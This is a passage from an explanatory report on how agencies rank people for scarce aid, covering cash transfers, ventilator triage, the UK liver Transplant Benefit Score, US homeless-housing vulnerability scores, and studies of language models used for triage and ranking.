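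The study used 16 ordinary traits, such as household size and members' ages, to predict how deprived each of 4,749 eligible households would be without the grant and how much each would gain from it. It then marked the half that would be most deprived and the half that would gain most. A household could be in both groups. The detailed results are in the 2022 version of the study.

| Compared on consumption | Most deprived half | Half that gains most |
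|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the grant, against the average | 31% lower | 25% higher |
| Household's gain from the grant | | 64% larger than for the most deprived |

Household size was by far the best predictor of both deprivation and gains. Larger households were better off per person and gained more in total, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. Households headed by young or old people were more likely to be deprived.

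To decide whom a planner should pay, Haushofer and colleagues valued an extra dollar at each level of consumption using the function *W*(*y*) = (1 − e^(−α*y*))/α, where *y* is consumption per person and a higher α gives more weight to the poor. One way to interpret α is by the sure payment someone would value as much as a coin toss for $100 or nothing. At α = 0, that payment is $50, and a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. A planner choosing between paying only those who gain most and paying only the most deprived would switch to the most deprived once α was high enough to lower the sure payment to about $36. Even at $33, a planner free to mix the groups would choose 64% of recipients from outside the most deprived half.

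This is good evidence that the two groups differ, at least for a large one-off grant that a family can invest. It is much weaker evidence about Novissi, whose payments of about $20 a month were meant to keep people fed. On the study's food security index, the most deprived gained as much as anyone, although total food spending rose more among the households that gained most overall. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and was on its board at the time.

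The moral conclusion is more doubtful than the measurement. Widows and households with few working-age adults tended to gain less, and the researchers warn that paying whoever gains most could deepen such inequalities. Their function adds up gains across people, so it cannot represent a widow's complaint that she is passed over because she has no grown children to put to work. The researchers suggest giving cash to those who can use it best and other help to the most deprived, which is fair only if someone funds the other help.

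Predicting how much households will gain from aid is also harder than predicting how poor they are. When the team repeated the exercise with ordinary regression, the method most poverty formulas use, the predicted gain was more than twice what the selected households actually gained. An agency would need a large randomised trial before it could choose people by predicted gain, and Togo had no time for one in 2020.

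### Better data, more people or larger payments

An agency can also improve a programme without changing whom it puts first. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues let the planner change the size of the payment in their Ethiopian simulation, which also compared conducting more interviews with offering more places.

When the planner had data on a fifth of households and places for 5%, it could do more good by paying fewer households more than $100 each. As the budget grew, the best plan jumped from large payments for a few to smaller payments for many. When the planner could also buy more data, the jump disappeared, and data and aid grew together more smoothly.

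The measure they used values a dollar more the less a household has, which helps explain why larger payments to fewer households can score higher. A second $100 for a household living on $500 a year counts about four times as much as a first $100 for a household living on $1,000. But if the next household in line also lived on $500, it would be better to pay that one instead. The case for spreading the money therefore depends on how reliably the agency can find the next poor household, and it often can't do that with bad data.

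Aiken and colleagues had applied the same measure to Novissi's rural budget of about $4 million. An equal split among the 154,238 people registered would have given each person $26. Every selection method they tested scored better than an equal split, provided the planner chose the right number of recipients and size of payment.

Both simulations assume that equally poor households gain equally from the same payment, and that the poorest therefore always gain most. The gains of the Kenyan households didn't follow that pattern. A planner who used measured gains instead might pay different people, and might also find that it was a mistake to spend money on a better poverty score.

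## Ventilators and donor livers

A patient who can't breathe and gets no ventilator will usually die within hours, while a household that misses out on a cash grant can still borrow or look for work. Hospitals also face the same shortages repeatedly, so doctors and philosophers have had to spell out their standards for triage.

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) assesses eight standards. Two of them give priority to people for their usefulness to society, such as a nurse who can go back to work after treatment. The other six are listed below.

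| Standard | Main reason for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | Helps whoever is in most danger now | Can use up the resource on people who will die anyway |
| Youngest first | Helps those who have had the least life so far | Treats older people's lives as worth less |
| Most lives saved | Counts every life once | Ignores how long the survivors will live |
| Most life-years | Counts how long they will live | Puts disabled and chronically ill people behind |
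| Waiting time | Needs little information and lets doctors stay with their patients | Favours people who hear early and have good connections |
| Lottery | Is hard to corrupt | Ignores every difference between patients |

Persad and colleagues concluded that no single standard was enough. They proposed a "complete lives system", which favours younger people who haven't yet had a full life. It also considers prognosis, the number of lives saved and usefulness in an emergency, and uses a lottery for close cases. It excludes waiting time and treating the sickest first. According to *Allocating scarce medical resources during armed conflict*, treating the sickest first makes sense when a shortage is temporary, presumably because the healthier patient can have the next bed. In a permanent shortage, that bed may go to another, sicker patient.

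Critics replied that some of these principles lack a good moral foundation and that the system doesn't explain how to balance them when they conflict. Suppose a 20-year-old has a 30% chance of surviving with treatment and a 50-year-old has an 80% chance. Age favours the 20-year-old but prognosis favours the 50-year-old, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

Emanuel, Persad and colleagues put more weight on prognosis in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020). They advised hospitals to save the most lives and life-years, to give some priority to health workers, and to choose at random between patients with similar prognoses.

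### Ranking patients for ventilators

Crisis standards of care are the rules a hospital follows when it can no longer treat everyone in the normal way. When Covid-19 reached the United States, many states' standards ranked patients by their SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score. Doctors give 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), so the worst possible total is 24. Intensive care specialists designed the score in the 1990s to describe how sick a group of patients was, not to choose between individuals.

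New York's 2015 guidelines gave patients with a SOFA score above 11 the lowest priority for a ventilator. *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (White and Lo, 2020) described a points system from the University of Pittsburgh that other hospitals copied. The system gave each patient one to four points based on their SOFA score, and more points for other illnesses that would shorten their life. Patients with the fewest points came first, and ties went to the younger patient. The total therefore combined two standards, lives saved and years of life saved.

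The SOFA score was a poor guide to who would die of Covid-19. Raschke and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score*, checked it against the records of 675 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia who had needed a ventilator. They took the score from just before each patient went on the ventilator, which is when a triage team would have used it. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, SOFA ranked the one who died as sicker 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 66% for a ranking based on age alone.

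A hospital that cared only about accuracy would therefore have done better to rank patients by age than by SOFA score. Few people would accept that, which suggests that SOFA appealed to people partly because it looked purely medical. Ashana and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, also found that the score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. Under a strict SOFA ranking, some Black patients would have lost a ventilator to someone with a worse chance of survival.

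Disabled people objected before anyone had these results. In March 2020, advocacy groups complained to the civil rights office of the US health department about several states' plans. Alabama's plan, from 2010, listed people with severe intellectual disabilities as possible poor candidates for a ventilator. Alabama agreed in April not to use the plan, and Pennsylvania revised its guidelines that month. Tennessee and Utah settled with the office later that year.

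The settlements changed the rules as well as the offensive wording. Tennessee stopped penalizing patients who might need a ventilator for longer than others. Its revised plan also protected people who used their own ventilator at home, who had feared that a hospital would give it to someone else. Hospitals also had to adjust SOFA scores for existing disabilities. SOFA assesses the brain partly by how well a patient speaks, so without this adjustment, a woman who has never been able to speak would seem sicker than she was. Utah agreed to stop considering patients' long-term life expectancy.

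The drawback of the last change is that a patient with a year to live can rank equally with one who has forty, because the hospital counts only survival of the current illness. But doctors often underestimate how long and how well disabled people live, and a wrong guess here can be fatal. New York never put its ventilator guidelines into force, so nobody knows how its rules would have worked in practice.

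### What Maryland residents wanted

Years before the pandemic, Lee Biddison, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues had asked the public about this. They held 15 half-day forums around Maryland, some for the general public and some for health care workers. More than 300 people took part. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison and colleagues, 2018) describes the results.

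Participants heard about an imaginary flu pandemic in which hospitals had run out of ventilators. In small groups with a trained facilitator, they discussed six ways to choose who should get one: the best chance of surviving the illness, the most years of life afterwards, youth, usefulness to others in the pandemic, order of arrival, and a lottery. They also filled in questionnaires.

Both the public and the health workers most favoured people likely to survive the illness, and then those likely to live longer afterwards. Order of arrival and lotteries had much less support as the main rule. Participants generally wanted to combine several principles, as Persad and colleagues had recommended.

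The team then wrote a framework for the state, which it published in 2019 as *Too Many Patients*. The framework gave patients points for their risk of dying from the current illness and more points for other conditions likely to kill them within about a year. Stage of life could break a tie.

People who give up half a day to talk about ventilators aren't typical of a state's population, but unlike people answering a telephone poll, they have time to hear objections. The forums are good evidence of which general principles residents could accept. They are weaker evidence for the scoring, because residents said that survival should count, but the team chose SOFA to measure it.

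The forums also don't settle the dispute with disabled people. Maryland residents favoured patients who would live longer, the factor Utah dropped a few months into the pandemic. As with the latrines in the invented refugee camp, disabled patients need a right that doesn't depend on what the majority prefers.

### Five years of benefit

Unlike ventilators, which run short in emergencies, donor livers are always scarce. In spring 2025, 781 people were on the UK waiting list, according to the *Liver transplantation report* from NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation and allocation. Until 2018, NHSBT offered each liver to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors generally chose the patient in greatest need.

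NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains how that changed. In 2013, the organisation's liver advisers set up a working group and asked it to find the system that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joins the list. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by "transplant benefit". The advisers have also discussed the principles at annual meetings with patient groups.

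The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the NHS also considered ranking patients either by need alone or by "utility", which would favour whoever would live longest after the operation. Ranking by benefit combines the two.

The Transplant Benefit Score applies to most adults waiting for a liver from a donor who died of a brain injury. These make up about half of donor livers. Whenever one becomes available, software uses 28 facts about the donor and each patient to estimate two survival curves:

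score = ∫₀⁵ *S*₁(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ *S*₀(*t*) d*t*

Here *S*₁(*t*) is the patient's chance of being alive *t* years after receiving this liver, and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance of being alive without one. Each integral adds up one of these chances over time, which gives the average number of years the patient would live within the next five. Years after the fifth aren't counted. NHSBT offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. That patient's doctors can decline it but can't give it to someone else on their list.

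Ruth, 66, and Daniel, 30, are invented patients. For simplicity, we assume that each one's risk of death stays constant over time. Someone with a life expectancy of *L* years will then live an average of *L*(1 − e^(−5/*L*)) of the next five years.

| | Ruth, 66 | Daniel, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy with the liver | 15 years | 35 years |
| Life expectancy without it | 0.8 years | 3 years |
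| **Lifetime gain** | **14.2 years** | **32 years** |
| Years lived within the next five, with the liver | 4.25 | 4.66 |
| Years lived within the next five, without it | 0.80 | 2.43 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **3.45 years** | **2.23 years** |

Daniel would gain more than twice as much life as Ruth, but she gets the liver. Under the five-year limit, his 35 years after a transplant count as less than 5, and her 15 count as slightly more than 4. Because those figures are so close, the ranking depends mainly on how soon each of them would die without a transplant.

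Ruth could still be the right choice. On these figures, Daniel has a 72% chance of surviving another year without a transplant, and Ruth has 29%. If whoever waits is certain to get a liver in a year, provided they survive, giving this one to Ruth would save more lives on average and slightly more years of life (about 41 for the two of them, compared with 40 if Daniel goes first).

But Daniel isn't certain to get the next liver. The score doesn't count how long he has waited, and patients like Ruth keep joining the list. If they keep going ahead of him, he can lose all 32 years. If no second liver came, choosing Daniel would produce about twice as many years of life as choosing Ruth.

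### Younger patients and patients with cancer

Researchers used the records of 1,808 patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh to test the effect of age. By the standard measures, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49. But the algorithm predicted that the typical older patient would live 263 days without a transplant and the typical younger one 861 days. With a transplant, it predicted nearly the same survival for both, 1,599 days for the older patient and 1,573 for the younger. The median score was therefore 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely before they were sick enough to join the waiting list, while many younger ones had to become dangerously ill first.

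Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the algorithm mostly measures need. The five-year limit makes nearly everyone's predicted survival after a transplant look alike, so that prediction hardly affects the ranking. The developers chose five years because data for longer periods weren't readily available. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had warned that the limit would underestimate how much young people stood to gain.

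Narayanan and colleagues also describe a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it. She found that no doctor could override it and that she couldn't appeal. When she asked the health service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. A web tool built by outside researchers finally let her see how much her age counted against her.

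A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT refuted this by reporting that, over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score and another 285 through other routes. But these numbers don't show that young patients had a fair chance. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures, first reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than people over 60.

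The scheme's defenders have a good argument too. After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who helped to develop the scheme, report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the list fell significantly in its first two years and that survival after transplants didn't get worse. Before the launch, they simulated ranking patients by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the best results for deaths and life-years together.

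Later results are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows patients up to September 2025. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6% and 12%. The pandemic and the supply of livers also affected these numbers, and national sharing replaced regional sharing on the same day the new score took effect, so nobody can tell from them how much the score itself achieved.

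Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) that adding liver cancer to a patient's record could make the algorithm predict a longer life without a transplant. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sets of records, and each model looked reasonable by itself. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score. NHSBT recalculated the weights in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital.

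Some patients are not ranked this way. Those whose liver has suddenly failed go first. People with certain rarer conditions, such as unbearable itching, are ranked by waiting time, and a random draw gives them about one in ten of the livers that reach the main adult list. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the patient. So the UK allocates livers by urgency, expected benefit, waiting time, random draw and clinical judgement.

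### Patients and the redesign

NHSBT reviewed the scheme in 2025. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients and their families to answer a survey about the scheme's goals. In a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked NHSBT to explain the calculation openly, reconsider the role of age, and count more than five years of benefit.

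Their other main request was for the score to include patients' quality of life while on the waiting list. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned how to end their life if it got any worse. Another could hardly sleep because of constant itching. A score based on survival curves can't measure this suffering, although both patients could describe their need clearly. The groups accepted that comparing quality of life between diseases is hard.

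The draft recommendations largely met these requests, judging by *NLOS*, PSC Support's reply that September. (PSC, primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood.) The review proposed a score based on need that could include quality of life and would no longer count age without adjustment. It also proposed a tool for calculating scores and a way for patients to appeal against their priority. The charity supported all this but noted that NHSBT had not made some changes agreed more than five years earlier. Until a new system had proved fair, it wanted doctors to keep their discretion over the livers that go to local centres, which had been a lifeline for some of its members.

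A score based on need could bring back the problem the benefit score was meant to solve, since the sickest patients may not live long with a new liver. But if the current score mostly measures need anyway, switching to a simpler one would lose little, and patients could check it.

NHSBT's senior staff make the final decision. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe was one of the researchers who had published the cancer findings. The bulletin also reported that every organ advisory group now had patient members and couldn't hold a valid meeting without them. At the start of 2026, the redesign had not yet happened, and the benefit score remained in the allocation policy.

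NHSBT can change a simpler rule faster. Children waiting for a heart used to rank behind adults when the donor was 16 or older. On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHSBT announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Parents could see what was wrong with the heart rule without a statistician, while young liver patients needed a web tool and a newspaper investigation to show what was wrong with theirs.

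### Language models as triage officers

Hospitals could also use a language model to prioritize patients based on their notes. Models can match doctors at judging urgency. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department*, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the notes of 10,000 pairs of emergency patients whom staff had placed in different categories of urgency. It picked the more urgent patient in 89% of the pairs. In a sample of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a doctor scored 86%.

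Irrelevant details about a patient can change what models recommend. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, keeping the medical facts the same and changing only the description of the patient, for example by adding that he was Black, homeless or rich. Some labels changed the urgency of treatment and the tests that the models recommended. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich.

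In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer product on 60 cases written by doctors, varying the circumstances of each. The system recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but its advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to change its advice if a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but a hospital would have to repeat them with its own notes and patients to find out.

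In those tests, doctors could say which answers were wrong. Choosing who gets a kidney is different because doctors have no special authority over whether youth should count. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models pairs of invented patients and compared their choices with people's answers to similar questions. The models weighted some traits very differently than people did. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when offered a coin toss, an option people used more often. Further training on a small number of human answers often brought the models closer to people on both points.

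That training needs reliable human answers, but people waver too. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues gave people the same kidney dilemmas on different days, and people changed their answers to the controversial ones more than a tenth of the time. A model that always gives the same answer would look more consistent. But when two patients have equal claims, choosing at random may be better, and a hospital can toss a coin without a model.

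## Vulnerability scores for housing in North America

Homeless people in American cities often wait on a list too, and a score helps decide their place on it. For most of the past decade, that score came from what they told an interviewer about their health, their debts, and whether they sold sex or carried drugs, whereas a liver patient's score comes largely from medical tests.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires the local services it funds to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. Their scarcest resource is permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with long-term help from support staff. Rapid rehousing, which mostly means temporary help with the rent, costs less. HUD left each area to choose how to measure vulnerability. Many chose a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance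 Tool), which became "an industry leader", according to *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (National Alliance to End Homelessness, 2022).

### Seventeen points

The consultancy OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions released the VI-SPDAT in 2013 for a campaign to register and house homeless people. It was free and already included in much of the software that services used, and it spread to more than a thousand communities.

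The version for single adults has about 35 questions. Under the 2015 rules, the maximum score is 17, roughly one point for each kind of problem. Some questions share a point. For instance, trips to an emergency room, ambulance rides, hospital stays, calls to crisis services, dealings with the police and nights in jail together earn one point, and only if they total at least four in six months. A score of 8 or more indicates permanent supportive housing, 4 to 7 indicates rapid rehousing, and 3 or less indicates no housing help.

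Ray, a hypothetical 52-year-old, has lived in his car for 14 months. He gets one point for where he sleeps and another for how long he has been homeless. He gets three more because he has been attacked since losing his home, owes money, and has nothing in his week that gives him pleasure. Heart disease and depression that makes it hard for him to live alone add two points, bringing his score to 7. Ray also drinks, and a shelter once threw him out for it. If he admits this, he gets one point for substance use and another for having physical, mental and drinking problems together. His score would then be 9, which is above the threshold for a permanent home.

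Ray may well keep quiet about his drinking, because he has learned that it gets people thrown out of places and has no way of knowing that here it counts in his favour. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) reports that written instructions in Los Angeles told interviewers not to volunteer the score or explain how it was calculated. The secrecy makes the interview harder to game, but it also penalises people who hide things out of shame or fear. A parent answering the family version has to tell a stranger whether any of her children has suffered abuse in the past six months.

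In research quoted in *Deficiencies of the VI-SPDAT*, an article from the software company Bitfocus, scores also varied between interviewers, and most people scored higher when they took the questionnaire again. A service that sees only the total can't tell whether they had come to trust the interviewer, learned which answers helped, or become worse off.

The racial gap is better documented. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. While the county used the VI-SPDAT, white people averaged 8.4 points and Black people 7.5. Staff treated people with equal scores alike, but 17.6% of white people's assessments led to a place in a housing programme, compared with 14.5% of Black people's.

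In December 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT and support the latest version only until 2022. It agreed with critics that the questionnaire was not designed with racial equity in mind. It also blamed users for letting a "Decision Assistance Tool" make the decisions. That is partly fair, because users can still make the decisions themselves. In Napa County, California, for example, service providers make referrals at a group meeting. But a form that turns a total score into a type of housing makes it easy for busy staff to accept the result without considering anything else.

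OrgCode also pointed out that people who had been homeless had helped shape the questions. Communities had asked for a question about trauma and abuse, and trauma experts had worded it. OrgCode later conceded that it might have been the wrong question, or asked in the wrong way. Consulting people once, before anyone has tried the questions in the field, isn't enough.

Some places kept the questionnaire anyway. Bitfocus's *Forms & Manuals*, a page for services in Santa Clara County, California, lists VI-SPDAT forms updated in June 2025.

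### Los Angeles rewrites the interview

Los Angeles had about 69,000 homeless people in 2022. Black people made up 30% of them but only 9% of the general population. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes how university researchers spent three years redesigning the questionnaire for single adults with an advisory board. Nearly three-quarters of the board's members had been homeless. A separate planning group represented public agencies and funders.

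These groups and the researchers first had to agree on what the score should predict. They chose "adverse events" such as jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death, which the county already recorded. The VI-SPDAT predicted these events little better than a random guess. It also gave Black and Latino people lower scores than white people even when they were more likely to come to harm.

The researchers then looked for the questions and weights that best predicted these events. The board found that an early version was too short and left out important subjects, so the researchers revised it. The final version, with 19 questions, raised a measure of accuracy by 11% and cut measured racial bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black people and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino people.

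Board members rewrote questions they found confusing or hurtful, voted on the wording and tried it out in role-plays. They also decided that staff shouldn't hold the interview at a first meeting and should offer a break after difficult questions. In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, both groups liked the changes.

The accuracy figures come from answers to the old questions, so they don't measure how well the new wording works. If people now answer more freely, as the researchers expect, the weights may need to change. CESTTRR recommends regular checks for this reason.

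The board had far more influence than the patients in the hospital cost programme, who had none, but it chose only from harms that appear in official records. A woman who stays with a violent man because he has a flat may never appear in those records. A jail stay reflects police decisions as well as a person's vulnerability.

By April 2026, the 19 questions had replaced the old adult survey and were called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. According to *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), a flyer for staff, the result can help connect people to "the right type of housing". The researchers, however, had wanted staff to use the score only to rank people, with no cutoff for eligibility, and to use other information to decide which kind of housing suited each person.

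### Allegheny County looks people up

In August 2020, Allegheny County stopped interviewing most people to score their vulnerability. Former clients had complained in focus groups about the VI-SPDAT, a 45-minute interview that could bring back old trauma. The county's human services department developed the replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, with researchers at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand.

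The county and its researchers chose three harms to predict over the next 12 months: a stay in jail, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, and four or more emergency room visits. Hospital stays and emergency visits count only if Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for them. A separate model predicts each harm from county records, including those on jail, courts, child welfare, health care and past use of homeless services. Race isn't an input. Software combines the three results into a score from 1 to 10.

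This spares people the questions, but it works badly for anyone the county has little data on. Staff therefore have to use a short interview for people who are new to the county, haven't lived there consistently or are fleeing domestic violence. The interview consists of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted risk, and the county uses the higher of the two scores.

Cheng and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the tool, compared the results before and after the change. The old and new scores had little in common, with a correlation of only 0.22. Black and white people received similar scores from the records. Even so, the gap in who got a place remained:

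| Assessments that led to a place in a housing programme | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| After the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |

When the score came from records alone, Black and white people got places at similar rates. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the back-up interview. White people were about twice as likely to have one, mostly because the county had thinner records on them. Of those interviewed, 30% of white people got a place, compared with 15% of Black people. But there were only 399 interviews, and white people were also more likely to meet other conditions for housing, such as long-term homelessness, so the study can't show how much of the gap the interview caused.

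Being placed in a programme also doesn't mean that someone has a home yet. Staff try to contact people on the waiting list for an update every 45 days, and remove anyone they can't reach who isn't in a shelter or an outreach programme. The study's data end in March 2022 and include the pandemic, so they are a poor guide to how the tool performs in 2026.

### Two ways to share too few homes

Better questions and records improve the score. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) instead examines the rule for allocating housing places based on scores or categories.

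A hierarchical rule serves the top group completely before anyone in the next group gets anything. If the places run out partway through a group, its members have equal chances. A weighted rule gives each group a fixed share of the places. With *B* places, a group of *n* people with a share *w* has this chance per person:

chance = *w* × *B* / *n*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose 100 families and 300 single adults need homes. One city puts families first. Another reserves 70% of homes for families and 30% for single adults.

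| Homes | Families first: families / singles housed | 70–30 split: families / singles housed |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 100% / 13% | 98% / 14% |
| 110 | 100% / 3% | 77% / 11% |
| 40 | 40% / 0% | 28% / 4% |

With 140 homes, a city's choice of rule hardly matters. Under the hierarchical rule, a family's chance of getting a home is 30 times a single adult's when the supply falls to 110, and single adults have no chance when it falls to 40. Under the weighted rule, everyone's chances fall together, and families always have seven times the chance of single adults.

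The choice also affects groups that neither rule mentions. Moon and Guha used Toronto shelter data, in which refugee claimants are more likely than others to be in families. With enough homes for 5% of the shelter population, putting families first gave refugee claimants a 5.5% chance of getting one and everyone else a 4.4% chance. An official might see a gap of about one percentage point, while someone who isn't a claimant would see that claimants had a 26% better chance. The 70–30 split reduced that relative gap to 13%.

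This doesn't make the weighted rule fairer. In the example with 40 homes, it houses 12 single adults instead of 12 families, and whether that is better depends on how badly off those particular people are. Moon and Guha also assume that there is a single round of allocation and that homes left over from one group's share stay empty, whereas a sensible city would fill them.

### When a better score widens the gap

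Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, found that more accurate scores can also widen relative gaps between groups when places are very scarce. In their model, one group has a higher average risk than another, and the agency serves whoever scores above a threshold. The ratio between the two groups' chances grows roughly in proportion to

e^(*t* × *ρ* × *Δ*)

where *t* is the height of the threshold, *ρ* is how closely the score follows actual risk (from 0 to 1), and *Δ* is the gap in average risk. Because *t* and *ρ* multiply each other, accuracy matters more as places become scarcer.

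In one simulation with a perfectly accurate score and places for 5% of people, 7.4% of the higher-risk group got a place, compared with 2.6% of the lower-risk group, a ratio of nearly three to one. With places for half of people, the same model gives about 60% and 40%. With places for 5% and a much noisier score (*ρ* = 0.4), it gives about 6% and 4%, because more people from the lower-risk group get places by mistake.

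Moon and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to risk scores for Toronto child welfare cases and American breast cancer patients. Neither test involved housing. The formula also assumes that there are only two groups, that their risks follow bell curves of equal width, and that the score is equally accurate for both.

"Trap" is a loaded word for this. If one group really is in more danger, an accurate score helps identify the people HUD wants to house first, while using a noisy one means some of their homes go to people in less danger. The result is more worrying when the gap between groups comes from a bad proxy, as it did in the hospital cost programme. In Los Angeles, a more accurate score also had less measured bias, so greater accuracy doesn't have to make a score less fair.

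The researchers suggest that agencies could group people into broad bands and draw lots within each, or increase the supply of housing. Bands would suit the questionnaire because Ray can score 7 or 9 depending on his mood.

### Language models as caseworkers

A service short of staff could give a language model the answers and ask it to rank people. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues tried this in *Street-Level AI* (2025), using VI-SPDAT answers from 1,584 households in St. Louis. To protect people's privacy, they ran two small models on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households and chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing, which is longer-term and comes with support. A standard method then turned these choices into a ranking. The researchers ran the process twice with each model.

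The table gives correlations on the same scale as in the Indonesian experiment. A negative correlation means that a high place in one ranking tended to go with a low place in the other.

| Correlation | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run with second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run with second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama with VI-SPDAT score | −0.18 and −0.19 | −0.07 and −0.20 | −0.15 and −0.16 |
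| DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT score | 0.12 and 0.07 | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first list could be anywhere on its second. The models didn't match caseworkers' decisions well either. In pairs of single adults where only one had received intensive housing help, the VI-SPDAT ranked the recipient higher about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 51% to 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance, including the official scores. Caseworkers' decisions are a rough standard, though, because they also depend on which homes are free that week.

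Disagreement with the VI-SPDAT doesn't in itself show that the models chose badly, given that questionnaire's record. The models were also given descriptions of the two kinds of help and asked which household to prioritise, without being told to put the most vulnerable first.

In a separate test, the researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households that members of the public had judged in an earlier study. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the household at lower risk and GPT-3.5 favoured the one at higher risk, a split much like the one among ordinary people. A service that does not state which principle to follow could therefore get the opposite of HUD's policy, and switching models could change the policy it gets.

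In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions within a single run, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three. Of three small models, Llama had the lowest rate of contradictions. Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable but usually had the highest rate. With more households and comparisons, the rankings became more stable, but the rate of contradictions stayed about the same. A service that checks only whether it gets the same list twice could therefore miss contradictions. A model with a perfectly consistent bias would pass both that check and a check for contradictions.

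All the models that ranked the St. Louis households had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. Larger models may well be more consistent, but someone would still have to specify whether risk or benefit comes first.

### The interview or the record

Interviews are demanding for people at a bad time in their lives, and they favor those who know what to say. In a 2020 survey of 45 service providers in Los Angeles, more than two-thirds said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious problem. Using records avoids these questions, and records are much harder to embellish. But they contain only what public agencies noticed. If Ray has never been to jail or used Medicaid, the county has no record of his nights in the car. He also may not know what information it does have about him.

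Looking people up in county records makes good sense when their record is long and recent, because it saves them from telling a stranger things the county already has on file. It would be better still if anyone could also ask for an interview, which now depends mostly on rules about missing data. Because Allegheny counts the higher score, an interview can't lower a person's own score. But it can push other people down the list, so the county has to watch who gets one.

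Dropping the VI-SPDAT interview also takes away less of people's say than it might seem to, because nearly all its questions collect facts about their troubles. In the list for single adults that Pokharel and colleagues reproduce, the only question about whether people would want a service concerns a programme for those living with HIV or AIDS.

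## Home care in Australia, where assessors could not overrule the algorithm

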